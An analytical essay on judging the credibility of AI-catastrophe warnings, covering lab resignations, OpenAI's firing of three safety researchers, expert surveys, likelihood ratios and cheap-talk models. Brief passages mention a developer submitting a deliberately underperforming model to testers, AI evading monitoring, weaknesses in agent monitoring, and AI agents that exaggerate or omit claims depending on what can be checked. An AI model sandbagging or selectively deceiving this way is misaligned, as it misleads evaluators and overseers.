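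Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned two years later. The company wanted departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and TIME reports that he refused to sign, which put about $2 million of his equity at stake. According to Alexander, Kokotajlo then started a nonprofit that warns about AI, and he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%.

Kokotajlo may never have lost the money. After the journalist Kelsey Piper exposed the terms in 2024, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity (shares the employee has fully earned) and never would. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes both Piper and Altman. But Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* describes leaked documents, signed by senior executives, that threatened former employees' equity. Kokotajlo's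 sincerity is best judged by what he expected to lose when he refused the terms, and he had good reason then to take the threat seriously.

Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon told Mills. Mills adds that researchers who had resigned over safety before Coxon presumably kept their vested shares.

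Former employees can keep a financial stake in the company they left. Fortune's *‘I’m just stuck’* (2026) profiles a former OpenAI researcher who still holds $700,000 of equity that he considers overvalued. Coxon's own OpenAI shares will lose value if his warning leads to a pause in AI development, and gain value if it works as advertising.

### What a sacrifice is evidence of

A costly signal is a sacrifice that would be too great for someone who did not believe the message it supports. Giving up a fortune to speak is a good example, but it is much better evidence that the speaker believes the message than that the message is true.

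Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. Suppose also that 60% of safety researchers would expect a catastrophe if one were coming, and that 30% would expect one even if it weren't, because worried people choose that work. Finally, suppose that 20% of the researchers who expect a catastrophe would give up a fortune to say so, compared with 1% of the others, who might do it out of principle or because of a grudge.

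When a researcher makes the sacrifice, the chance that she believes her warning rises from 33% to 91%, but the chance that a catastrophe is coming rises only from 10% to 17%. Even a sacrifice that no one would make without believing the warning could raise the chance of catastrophe only to 18%, because a listener who was certain of her belief would still have to allow for the chance that she was mistaken.

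A researcher who joined unworried and later became alarmed would be more informative. If 30% of unworried recruits would become alarmed when the danger is real and 5% when it isn't, her change of mind would raise a listener's estimate of the danger from 10% to 40%. Coxon doesn't fit this description well. He joined Anthropic for its reputation for safety, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026).

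Geoffrey Hinton spent decades developing the methods behind today's AI, then left Google in 2023 to warn about them, and put the chance that they would destroy humanity between 10% and 50%. Alexander counts him among the experts with no ties to a big company, which was true only after he resigned. But Yann LeCun knows the same research and isn't worried. News coverage also favours people who become alarmed over those who become less worried, so the public hears about an unrepresentative set of changes of mind.

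Coxon said things that a person with a grudge would probably have left out. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would do later. He also told the Wall Street Journal that in the most aggressive scenarios, events could be out of control by the end of 2027. That claim is at least partly testable, although the word "could" makes it hard to prove wrong.

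Some employees leave AI developers because they want others to believe them. When Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI in October 2024, he wrote that claims about AI's urgency are "often dismissed as hype when they come from industry" (Fortune, 2024). He also complained of tightening limits on what he could publish. He had shown Altman a draft of his resignation post, so bitterness seems an unlikely reason for his departure.

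### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 it became public that OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in.

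Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their account, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, on 8 October. They write that they acted in good faith within the company's rules at the time, and that OpenAI was still making up its policies for an unprecedented investigation. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and told the executive within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies.

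OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that each had violated policy more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also shared an internal memo expressing strong agreement with the researchers' recommendations. OpenAI has not publicly described the information or the conduct involved.

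Two weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked to see the researchers' personal phones, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved channel but said its use was not the only reason for the firings.

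Both accounts could be largely true, because employees can break a rule and a company can choose to enforce it only against people it finds inconvenient. It would help to know whether OpenAI has dismissed staff on other teams for similar breaches. Nobody can now check what the disappearing messages contained, which makes the dispute harder to settle. According to the researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for slower AI development, so if OpenAI wanted to punish dissent in general, it had hundreds of other targets. But signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues exposes an employee less than working closely with an auditor who is looking for the company's mistakes.

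The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to give outside auditors less access. Since then, METR has published weaknesses it found over the summer in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and OpenAI has said it is finalising contracts with outside assessors. Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have ongoing access similar to employees'. If the contracts offer much less, the researchers' account will look more likely.

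### What fear does to silence

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who think they might be next will speak up less. Wang wrote that colleagues would conclude that anyone who raised concerns could lose their job without explanation.

Suppose a safety researcher who sees a serious problem speaks publicly half the time, and one who sees no serious problem raises an alarm 5% of the time. A listener who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of a problem hears nothing from ten such researchers. If they decide independently, the estimate should fall to about 0.02%. Now suppose that fear cuts both rates to a fifth, 10% and 1%. The same silence lowers the estimate only to about 4%. (Colleagues influence one another, so their silence is weaker evidence than this in both cases.)

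Each warning is as informative as before, because a researcher who sees a problem is still ten times as likely to speak up as one who doesn't. But there are fewer warnings, and their absence is less reassuring.

Outsiders could infer even less from the silence of OpenAI's former staff before 2024. Piper found that the company's exit agreement forbade them from ever criticising it or admitting that the agreement existed. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter demanding a "right to warn". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes the letter's claim that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signatories gave few details of what they had seen. They blamed confidentiality agreements, so outsiders couldn't tell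 whether they had much more to say.

Hubinger kept his job at Anthropic after his September post. As long as Anthropic's safety staff can speak that openly, their silence is somewhat better evidence of a lack of concern than silence from OpenAI's. Most headlines left out the reassuring part of his post. State of AI notes that he thought the risk from current models was low but was worried about future systems that improve themselves.

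### Selection and pressure

Fear of dismissal changes what employees say without changing what they believe. Selection also affects the views heard from a company's staff, because it changes who is there to speak. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 safety researchers expect a catastrophe. If half of those 40 resign and a tenth of the other 60 do, 20 of the remaining 74 will be worried. Anonymous polls before and after the resignations would show the worried share falling from 40% to 27%, although nobody had changed their mind.

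OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, in May 2024 after the team's two leaders left. It had dissolved two more safety teams by February 2026, according to The Next Web. Former employee Daniel Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of highly capable AI had gone. He told Fortune (2024) that those who remained faced a "chilling effect" on publishing research about risk, and that the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence.

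Selection has the opposite effect at Anthropic, because the company recruits people who take the risk of extinction seriously. The opinions of the two companies' staff could therefore diverge even if neither group has learned anything the other doesn't know.

Comparing one person's statements before and after they leave a developer can isolate the effect of working there, as comparing S&P's ratings before and after 1974 isolated the effect of who paid. If the statements become starker after the person leaves, pressure was probably muting them. Paul Christiano shows little sign of this. He was already working on AI safety at OpenAI in 2017, left in 2021, and later put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at 50%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of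 control in the very near term. His worry seems to have led him to the job, and he still held it five years after leaving.

### Asking the experts

Academics risk their reputations when they warn about AI. They lose little by staying silent about a risk that proves real, since hardly anyone expects a professor to have warned them. Anonymous surveys remove most of these incentives, but people choose whether to answer, and small changes in wording affect the results.

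The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research organisation whose lead researcher, Katja Grace, has run four. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 respondents. Alexander reports that 1,580 researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, took part in the 2024 round. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put almost the same question to people who came to hear about AI risk at Harvard. Saeri, Graham and colleagues consulted specialists over three rounds for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

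| Who answered | What the question covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 661 AI researchers, same survey | The same outcome, caused by human inability to control AI | Median 10% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | More than half said at least 10% |
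| Audience at a Harvard event | Nearly the same as the first question | Median about 50%, mean 50.5% |
| 272 AI experts, late 2025 | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm within five years, for each of 24 risks | Above 10% for 18 of the 24 |

The second row is logically odd, because catastrophes caused by a loss of control are only some of those AI could cause, so they can't be more likely than all of them together. Different respondents saw the two versions, and the mention of control seems to have brought a vivid scenario to mind. The answers are therefore rough impressions, and a listener shouldn't make much of the difference between 5% and 10%. The 2024 result might reflect growing worry or just a different mix of wordings.

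About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts reached in 2023 replied. If half of them put the risk at 10% or more, the share among everyone reached could be anywhere from 7.5%, if none of those who didn't reply agreed, to 92.5%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone can't narrow the range. AI Impacts offered $50 for an answer, which should have drawn in some people without strong opinions. Grace defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, writing that misunderstandings have led people to underrate it.

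The Harvard audience shows how strong selection effects can be. People who chose to spend an evening on AI risk gave a median estimate ten times that of the researchers, before anyone had spoken. The people who ran that survey list other possible reasons for the gap, including two years of AI progress and an added condition that AI development goes "unimpeded". Those probably explain only part of such a large gap.

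News coverage of the 2023 survey often reported a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised both the survey and the headlines. The survey question also covered permanent disempowerment, in which people might survive but lose control of their future, so a typical estimate for extinction alone could be lower.

The study of 272 experts is even easier to misread. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. On average, the panel put the chance of a catastrophe from AI systems with dangerous capabilities by late 2030 at 21.5% if governments and companies take no new precautions. But the study counts a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe, which is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output. The hundreds of billions of dollars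 in damage that Amodei warns of would qualify even if nobody died. Saeri and colleagues say the figures summarise expert belief and are not calibrated frequencies.

People who agree to answer three rounds of questions about AI risk probably think the subject matters, and many of the panellists became co-authors of the study. An Australian bank, which has no obvious reason to want people alarmed about AI, paid for the study and reviewed its design but did not influence the analysis.

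*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI experts had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, and that the least worried were the least familiar with them. Learning about AI safety may have made people more worried, or worried people may have been more willing to learn about it. The survey recorded each person's views only once, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

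### Distance from the companies

To test Alexander's claim that outside experts are as worried as company staff, someone would have to ask both groups the same question.

In *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that 91% of staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly about the future. Anthropic's staff see unreleased models, but they also chose to work on AI and hold shares whose value depends on its progress. Any of these could produce the gap.

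Outside specialists expect slower progress than Anthropic's staff do. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that it does so this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have outstanding records on short-term questions. Some of the difference from Anthropic's staff comes from the question, because this milestone is much broader than one great discovery.

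In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Superforecasters are generalists with no career in AI to protect, but they were worse at predicting AI's progress. In the same tournament, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups were far too sceptical, but the specialists were less so. That is a reason to trust specialists more on how fast AI will improve, but a much weaker reason to trust them more on whether the result will be deadly.

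The general public is even further removed from the companies and is no less worried. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Someone who calls an event "somewhat likely" may have no particular probability in mind, and faces no consequences for the answer. In the same poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

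Opinions about policy are even weaker evidence. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher who thinks the chance of catastrophe is only 1% could reasonably agree, because so much is at stake.

### Who pays the safety organisations

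Nonprofits that work on AI risk depend on donors who fear it. If the danger came to seem small, many would lose their funding, so they have a reason to overstate it. Repeated false alarms would make governments trust them less, but only later.

Funding doesn't always determine findings. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that spends heavily on reducing AI risk, has funded both AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute nevertheless published superforecasters' median estimate of a 0.38% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, which sceptics have quoted since.

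Evaluators such as METR depend on AI companies for access. METR declined to comment to NPR on the OpenAI dismissals, although one of the dismissed researchers said he had lost his job for talking to METR. METR may have feared losing access, or it may have been reluctant to join someone else's employment dispute. Any such fear did not stop it from publishing its criticism of OpenAI's monitoring that same month.

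### What sceptics stand to lose

Sceptics suffer for missing a danger only after a disaster, but if they concede that the worried side has a point, readers who subscribe to their newsletters for the debunking may cancel immediately. Writers on the other side face the same problem. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Emily Bender and Alex Hanna published *The AI Con*. Anyone who has published a book with a title like that will find it embarrassing to settle on a moderate probability of catastrophe.

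Extreme forecasts also get more attention than typical ones, as they do in contests between economists. Kokotajlo's 80% and LeCun's lack of worry are both far from the median researcher's view, and journalists can quote them against each other. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* compares AI insiders who announce their personal odds of extinction with start-up founders pitching fantastic profits to investors, and suggests that some may pick a number to stand out. The article also criticizes left-leaning critics of AI for rejecting the September warnings by reflex. It adds that most of the insiders know very little about the fields where they expect disaster to originate, a criticism that would apply even if they were all sincere.

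LeCun's company is developing an alternative to the language models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. He therefore benefits if people think those models are limited, and if regulators think AI is safe. He held similar opinions before he founded the company, but he was working for Meta, another AI developer, at the time, so there is less evidence of his sincerity than of Amodei's.

Marcus sells books and a newsletter that depend on his reputation for criticizing AI hype, and he has a bet with Brundage that he wins if AI progresses slowly. Both give him an incentive to dismiss Coxon entirely, but he wrote that Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon and still called the overall account "disconcerting (and plausible)". His doubts about the timing are expected, so his agreement that two leading companies are thinking dangerously is more informative, because his readers don't come to him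 for that view.

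## Turning a biased warning into a usable probability

In a September post, Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10% and said that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people read the post as either a public-relations blunder or calculated fear marketing. Neither reading gives a listener a probability, but a listener can use six steps to derive one from a warning or a reassurance.

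1. Split the statement into parts that someone can check and parts that nobody can.
2. Ask how often this speaker would say the same thing if it were false.
3. Turn the answer into a likelihood ratio.
4. Look for other speakers who rely on the same evidence, and count that evidence once.
5. Update the prior.
6. Decide what to do about the result.

### Hubinger's post, step by step

The table splits up the post, including Hubinger's remark that the risk from current models is low.

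| Part of the post | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|
| People at Anthropic sincerely believe AI could kill everyone | Yes, with an anonymous staff survey run by outsiders |
| Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence | Mostly, since Anthropic could publish a plan or show one to outside evaluators |
| Current models pose little risk | Partly, from outside tests and reports of incidents |
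| The chance of extinction within a decade is over 10% | No |

If the first three parts check out, Hubinger is honest and well informed, but the 10% is still only his opinion, which listeners easily miss. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) built a game in which one AI agent sends another a mixture of checkable and uncheckable claims, and the second agent can check only a few. In their insurance example, the sender reports a real lab test, exaggerates the symptoms and leaves out the risk factors. The insurer's agent checks part of the claim and is still too generous. Senders also switched between inventing, exaggerating and omitting things, depending on what the other agent could check. People may behave differently from AI agents, but the advice to check whatever would change the answer most applies to both when checking is limited. In Hubinger's post,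 that is the claim that there is no plan, because lacking one makes a catastrophe more likely no matter who points it out.

The next step is to ask how often someone in Hubinger's position would write such a post if AI were not going to kill everyone. It would probably be fairly often, since Anthropic recruits people who fear extinction and he was backing up a former colleague whose warning was spreading fast. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), the former technology executive Steve Dowling attributes chief executives' warnings to fundraising, justifying their companies' existence, seeking attention and perhaps ego. These motives would produce warnings whether or not the danger was real, so each pushes the ratio towards 1. They apply less to Hubinger, who isn't a chief executive. He also admitted that his employer has no plan, which embarrasses Anthropic, and played down the risk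 from current models, which someone trying to cause alarm probably wouldn't have done.

Suppose 60% of people in his position would write such a post if the danger were real, and 30% if it weren't. The ratio is 2, so a listener who started at 2% moves to about 4%. Both percentages are guesses. A ratio of 1.2 would give 2.4%, and a ratio of 4 would give 7.5%, so the listener should conclude only that the probability is a few per cent.

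The number in the warning matters too. If Hubinger had seen overwhelming evidence, he would presumably have said 50% or 90%. So someone who already put the chance at 20% has little reason to raise it on hearing "over 10%", and might lower it.

A listener should also consider how the warning reached them. Suppose a company has 30 safety researchers, and each has a 10% chance of posting a warning if the danger is real and a 5% chance if it isn't. A post by one particular researcher has a ratio of 2. But the chance that at least one of the 30 posts is 96% if the danger is real and 79% if it isn't, so a listener who learns only that someone at the company posted a warning should use a ratio of 1.2. Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment work, and people who would have looked to him anyway can use the higher ratio. They should use the lower ratio for a little-known colleague whom reporters found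 by searching for alarmed researchers.

### Counting related voices once

Suppose three employees of a developer warn that a new system is dangerous. A listener who initially puts the probability of danger at 2% gives each warning a likelihood ratio of 4. If the listener treats the warnings as independent, the combined ratio is 64 and the probability rises to 57%. If all three employees are relying on the same internal test, the combined ratio is only 4 and the probability rises to 7.5%.

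Suppose the test flags 80% of dangerous systems and 20% of safe ones, and 20 out of 1,000 systems are dangerous. The test flags 16 of the dangerous systems and 196 of the safe ones, so 7.5% of the flagged systems are dangerous. The three employees will all report every flag, including the false ones. If the developer had run three separate tests with unrelated errors, all three would flag about 10 dangerous systems and 8 safe ones, and the listener would be right to raise the probability of danger to 57%.

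The second and third employees make it less likely that the first one lied about the test or misread it. But however many employees come forward, the listener shouldn't be more worried than if they had seen the test result themselves. If one of the three had also run a separate test with a ratio of 4, the combined ratio would be 16 and the probability about 25%.

Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei issued their warnings within four days of each other. All three had worked at Anthropic and heard many of the same arguments there. If each warning has a likelihood ratio of 2, a listener who starts at 2% and treats the warnings as independent ends up at 14%. A combined ratio of about 2.5 seems fairer, and gives about 5%.

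Axios defends Hubinger's figure by listing similar ones from Geoffrey Hinton (10% to 20%), Elon Musk (up to 20%) and Amodei (25%). Hinton has never worked at Anthropic, so his estimate is more independent of Hubinger's than Amodei's is. But all of them have taken part in the same public debate for years, and later speakers may have anchored on earlier numbers.

Sometimes the shared source is an organised campaign. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes a gathering in Berkeley, California, where people who usually made videos about romance novels, climate change or tech tips got advice on how to warn that rogue AI could wipe out humankind. Someone who sees ten of their videos has probably heard the same arguments ten times. Reassurances can also share a source. A dozen columns that repeat Altman's phrase "fear-based marketing"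 amount to one opinion, and Altman runs Anthropic's main rival.

Finding out what speakers have in common is often hard, but a listener can ask which of them would withdraw the warning if a particular test or argument turned out to be wrong, and group those speakers together.

The same steps apply to sceptics' statements. Suppose people in Yann LeCun's position would dismiss the danger 80% of the time if it were real and 95% of the time if it weren't. The ratio of the two is 0.84, which lowers the listener's probability from 5% to about 4%, roughly double the original 2%. Hearing both sides would move someone else from 0.1% to 0.2%, or from 5% to 10%, depending on where they started.

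### Consulting experts with opposite biases

A listener can learn more from an alarmist and someone inclined to reassure than from either alone. Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001) describes a decision-maker who consults two informed experts one after the other. Consulting the second never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but it always helps if they are biased in opposite directions, because each limits how far the other can exaggerate. The decision-maker may even learn the whole truth if the experts can rebut each other in a longer debate.

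Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, show that two experts with the same bias can reveal everything if neither hears the other first. Suppose both want to cause more alarm, and the listener always believes the milder of their reports. Neither gains by exaggerating, because the listener would still believe the other's honest report, and neither wants to understate the risk. This works only if both know the truth and haven't agreed on a story beforehand. The result is a good reason to interview two worried employees separately.

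Experts with opposite biases are harder to keep honest when they report at the same time on a single question. Suppose a danger has a severity between 0 and 1. The alarmist wants the listener's estimate to be 0.05 too high, and the reassurer wants it 0.05 too low. The alarmist reports 0.52 and the reassurer 0.50, and either could be lying. If the listener splits the difference at 0.51, whichever expert lied gains. To remove the gain from lying, the listener would have to act as if the severity were at most 0.42 or at least 0.60, though neither expert gave such a number. In a 1999 draft of his work, Battaglini rejects such responses as implausible and points out that they break down if there is even a tiny chance that an expert has made an honest mistake.

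The difficulty can disappear when there are two questions. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that two experts can then usually reveal everything they know, however large their biases, as long as they are biased in different directions. The listener asks each expert only about something on which that expert has no reason to mislead. His 1999 draft gives the example of the US House of Representatives' 1977 debate on the Clean Air Act. Environmentalists supplied data on health, and the car industry supplied data on jobs. Both sides chose their facts selectively, but legislators learned a good deal.

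Suppose a government has $100 million to divide among preventing a loss of control over AI, reducing present harms such as discrimination, and other uses. A safety campaigner wants too much spent on preventing loss of control, a civil-rights critic wants too much spent on present harms, and each would take the excess from other uses. The government can ask the campaigner how much to spend on present harms and the critic how much to spend on preventing loss of control, because each has an interest in answering that question accurately.

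There are several ways for this to fail.

- The campaigner may want to take money from present harms, and the critic may want to take it from preventing a loss of control. Both can then be trusted on how much the two problems need in total, but neither on how to divide it. Public arguments between these two camps often look like this.
- The options may be limited. If the campaigner says that present harms need $70 million and the critic says that loss of control needs $60 million, the answers exceed the budget, and the government can't tell who is wrong. Ambrus and Takahashi show that full honesty breaks down in such cases if the biases are large and point in different directions, though some information usually still gets through.
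- The experts may not know the truth. The model assumes that both do, and nobody knows the chance of extinction.

Experts with opposing incentives are most useful on questions where both have seen the evidence. Anthropic gains if the software flaws its model, Claude, finds are severe, while the programmers who maintain the software may prefer to hear that they aren't. Claude graded far more flaws as severe than the maintainers did, but those that both call severe almost certainly are. Reviews by outside firms came closer to the maintainers' grades than to Claude's.

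Hubinger and Gary Marcus have opposite reputations to protect, yet they agree that people inside the leading companies are seriously worried and that current models aren't about to kill everyone, so a listener can accept both points with some confidence. The two disagree about future systems, which neither has seen.

### What makes a warning hard to fake

A warning deserves a higher likelihood ratio if people who don't believe it would find it difficult or expensive to give. Outside testing is the clearest case. A company with a weak model couldn't have faked Claude Mythos Preview's results in the UK AI Security Institute's tests without building a stronger one. Faking weakness is much easier, because a developer can submit a version made to underperform and risk only that someone later tests the version on sale. So outside tests are better evidence that a model is dangerous than that it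 is safe.

Anthropic also kept Mythos Preview off general sale, which was costly if customers would have paid for it. Suppose the model would have earned $200 million a month, and the company withheld it for two months. A company that didn't believe its own warning would still do this if it expected the publicity to bring in more than the $400 million it gave up, or if it lacked the computing power to serve everyone, in which case the delay would cost it almost nothing. The strength of the evidence depends on the cost minus everything the company gains from the delay, which outsiders rarely know. The cost to Anthropic probably rose on 30 April, when customers could already buy a comparable model from OpenAI.

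Penalties for false statements make some parts of Anthropic's prospectus more credible than others. If the company hid a security failure that could lead to $8 billion in claims, even a 5% chance of discovery would mean an expected cost of $400 million, whereas the sentence about existential risk cost nothing to include. Penalties also give companies a reason to leave things out. In the game Mahmud and colleagues designed, senders lose points when a check contradicts their statements, which makes omission more attractive than lying.

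A dated prediction can damage the speaker's credibility only later, if it fails. The Future of Life Institute's *Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) records that Amodei warned Congress in 2023 that AI could enable the creation of bioweapons within two to three years. In June 2026, near the end of that period, he was still describing biological risks as a future problem, which suggests that by his own account the earlier warning was premature. He has lost little credibility over it, partly because he said "could". The institute, which campaigns for stronger safeguards, counts such warnings in Anthropic's favour, so a company can even earn some credit by issuing them.

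A failed prediction also hurts the speaker more if they still have a lot to lose when the date arrives. The deadline for Amodei's warning about a takeover of the internet is September 2027, ten months after Anthropic's shares began trading. An executive who planned to sell shares and retire before then would have less reason to be careful about the date than one who expected to run the company for another decade.

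None of these four things can directly support Hubinger's 10% estimate. There is no test of extinction, he kept his job, no law penalises a mistaken opinion about the future, and a decade without extinction would be only weak evidence against the estimate. His warning would carry more weight if he added a dated prediction about something smaller, such as when an AI system will first evade its developer's monitoring for a month.

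### From a probability to a decision

Someone who distrusts Hubinger might divide his 10% figure by ten, leaving 1%. A precaution that removed a 1% risk entirely would be worth taking if it cost less than 1% of the loss. A precaution that halved the risk would have to cost less than 0.5%.

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $2 trillion, and a listener puts the chance of one in the next decade at 1%. A rule requiring outside tests would cost $5 billion over the decade and halve that chance. This would prevent $10 billion in expected losses, so the rule is worthwhile. A year-long pause in development would also halve the chance but would cost $200 billion, so it would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 20%. A second listener who believed Hubinger's 10% would reach the same two decisions. People who argue about whether the risk is 1% or 10% may therefore disagree less about what to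 do than they think, except on precautions that are worth their cost at 10% but not at 1%.

Many Americans already separate whether they trust AI executives' warnings from whether they want someone to check the companies' products. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which describes focus groups on AI safety messages, reports that participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The proposals included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. In September's Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

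### Can an alarmist win by naming a large enough loss?

If small probabilities can justify action, someone could demand almost anything by describing a big enough disaster. Dividing the claim's probability by a thousand doesn't prevent this, because the speaker can make the disaster a thousand times worse. Philosophers call the extreme version Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising a fantastic reward the next day.

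One reply is that larger losses should start with lower priors. Inventing an enormous danger is as easy as inventing a small one, but most real disasters are small, so a larger claim is more likely to be invented. If doubling the claimed loss at least halves its probability, the speaker gains nothing by exaggerating, but the probability may not fall that fast.

Another response to the objection is to limit how much any loss can count. Suppose a government valued preventing extinction at $5,000 trillion, roughly 40 years of the world's output. It would then pay at most $5 billion to remove a one-in-a-million risk, and $5 million to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. People who care about everyone who might ever live would reject that limit, and for them the objection is harder to answer.

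The precaution may also risk a disaster. Some conservative men in the focus groups worried that if the United States restrained its AI companies, nothing would restrain China, although most of them supported a binding international agreement. When both sides warn of a disaster, the listener has to ask how much each policy would change the chance of each one, not just which is more frightening.

These replies matter most for tiny probabilities, and 1% isn't tiny. Households insure against fires that are less likely than that in any given year. The problem with the 1% is that it came from dividing Hubinger's number by ten. If he had said 50%, the same method would have given 5%, so the speaker can choose the answer. A listener can avoid this by starting from a prior and asking how much more likely the warning would be if the risk were real than if it weren't. For a speaker who names bigger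 numbers whatever the facts, that ratio is close to 1, so the warning should barely change the listener's estimate.

### Experiments on how the public responds

No published experiment seems to have shown people the same warning of AI catastrophe attributed at random to different sources, such as a chief executive, a professor and a former employee, though several studies come close.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short message beforehand saying the chatbot was biased against their party made it less persuasive. So people discount a source when they're told it is biased, at least when the source is a chatbot and the bias is political. The experiment doesn't show whether they discounted it by the right amount.

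Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans a positive or negative text about AI's effect on the environment, from either a scientist or a journalist, and then asked for their own view on a scale from −100 to 100. Negative texts lowered the average by 30 points when they came from a journalist and 28 from a scientist. Positive texts raised it by 21 points from a journalist and 20 from a scientist. The messenger made almost no difference, but neither the scientist nor the journalist had an obvious stake in AI, so the experiment can't show how people treat a warning from someone who does. The negative texts also lowered people's stated intention to use AI by 9 points. This is weak evidence against the idea that warnings help sell AI, because high electricity use is not the kind of danger that makes a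 product seem powerful.

Surveys suggest that people would discount warnings from AI companies. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), university researchers and international bodies were among the sources Americans trusted for guidance on AI safety, and one in five trusted nobody. ScienceBlog's *Americans trust AI scientists less than climate experts* describes surveys from 2023 to 2025 in which AI scientists ranked last in credibility among the groups of scientists compared. But the nearly identical reactions to the scientist and the journalist suggest that the trust people report may not match how they react to an actual warning.

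Existential risk may be a hard subject to interest people in, whoever raises it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that the extinction theme did worst in every demographic group, while threats to jobs and children did best.

A persuasive speaker can still change minds in an hour. At the Harvard event, people gave their estimates before anyone spoke, then heard Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that among the 89 people whose answers could be compared, the median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70%, with the largest changes among those who knew least about the subject. There was no comparison group, and some people may have answered as they thought the organisers wanted. The 89 new estimates also rest largely on the same evening's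 arguments, so readers should count them as roughly one piece of evidence.

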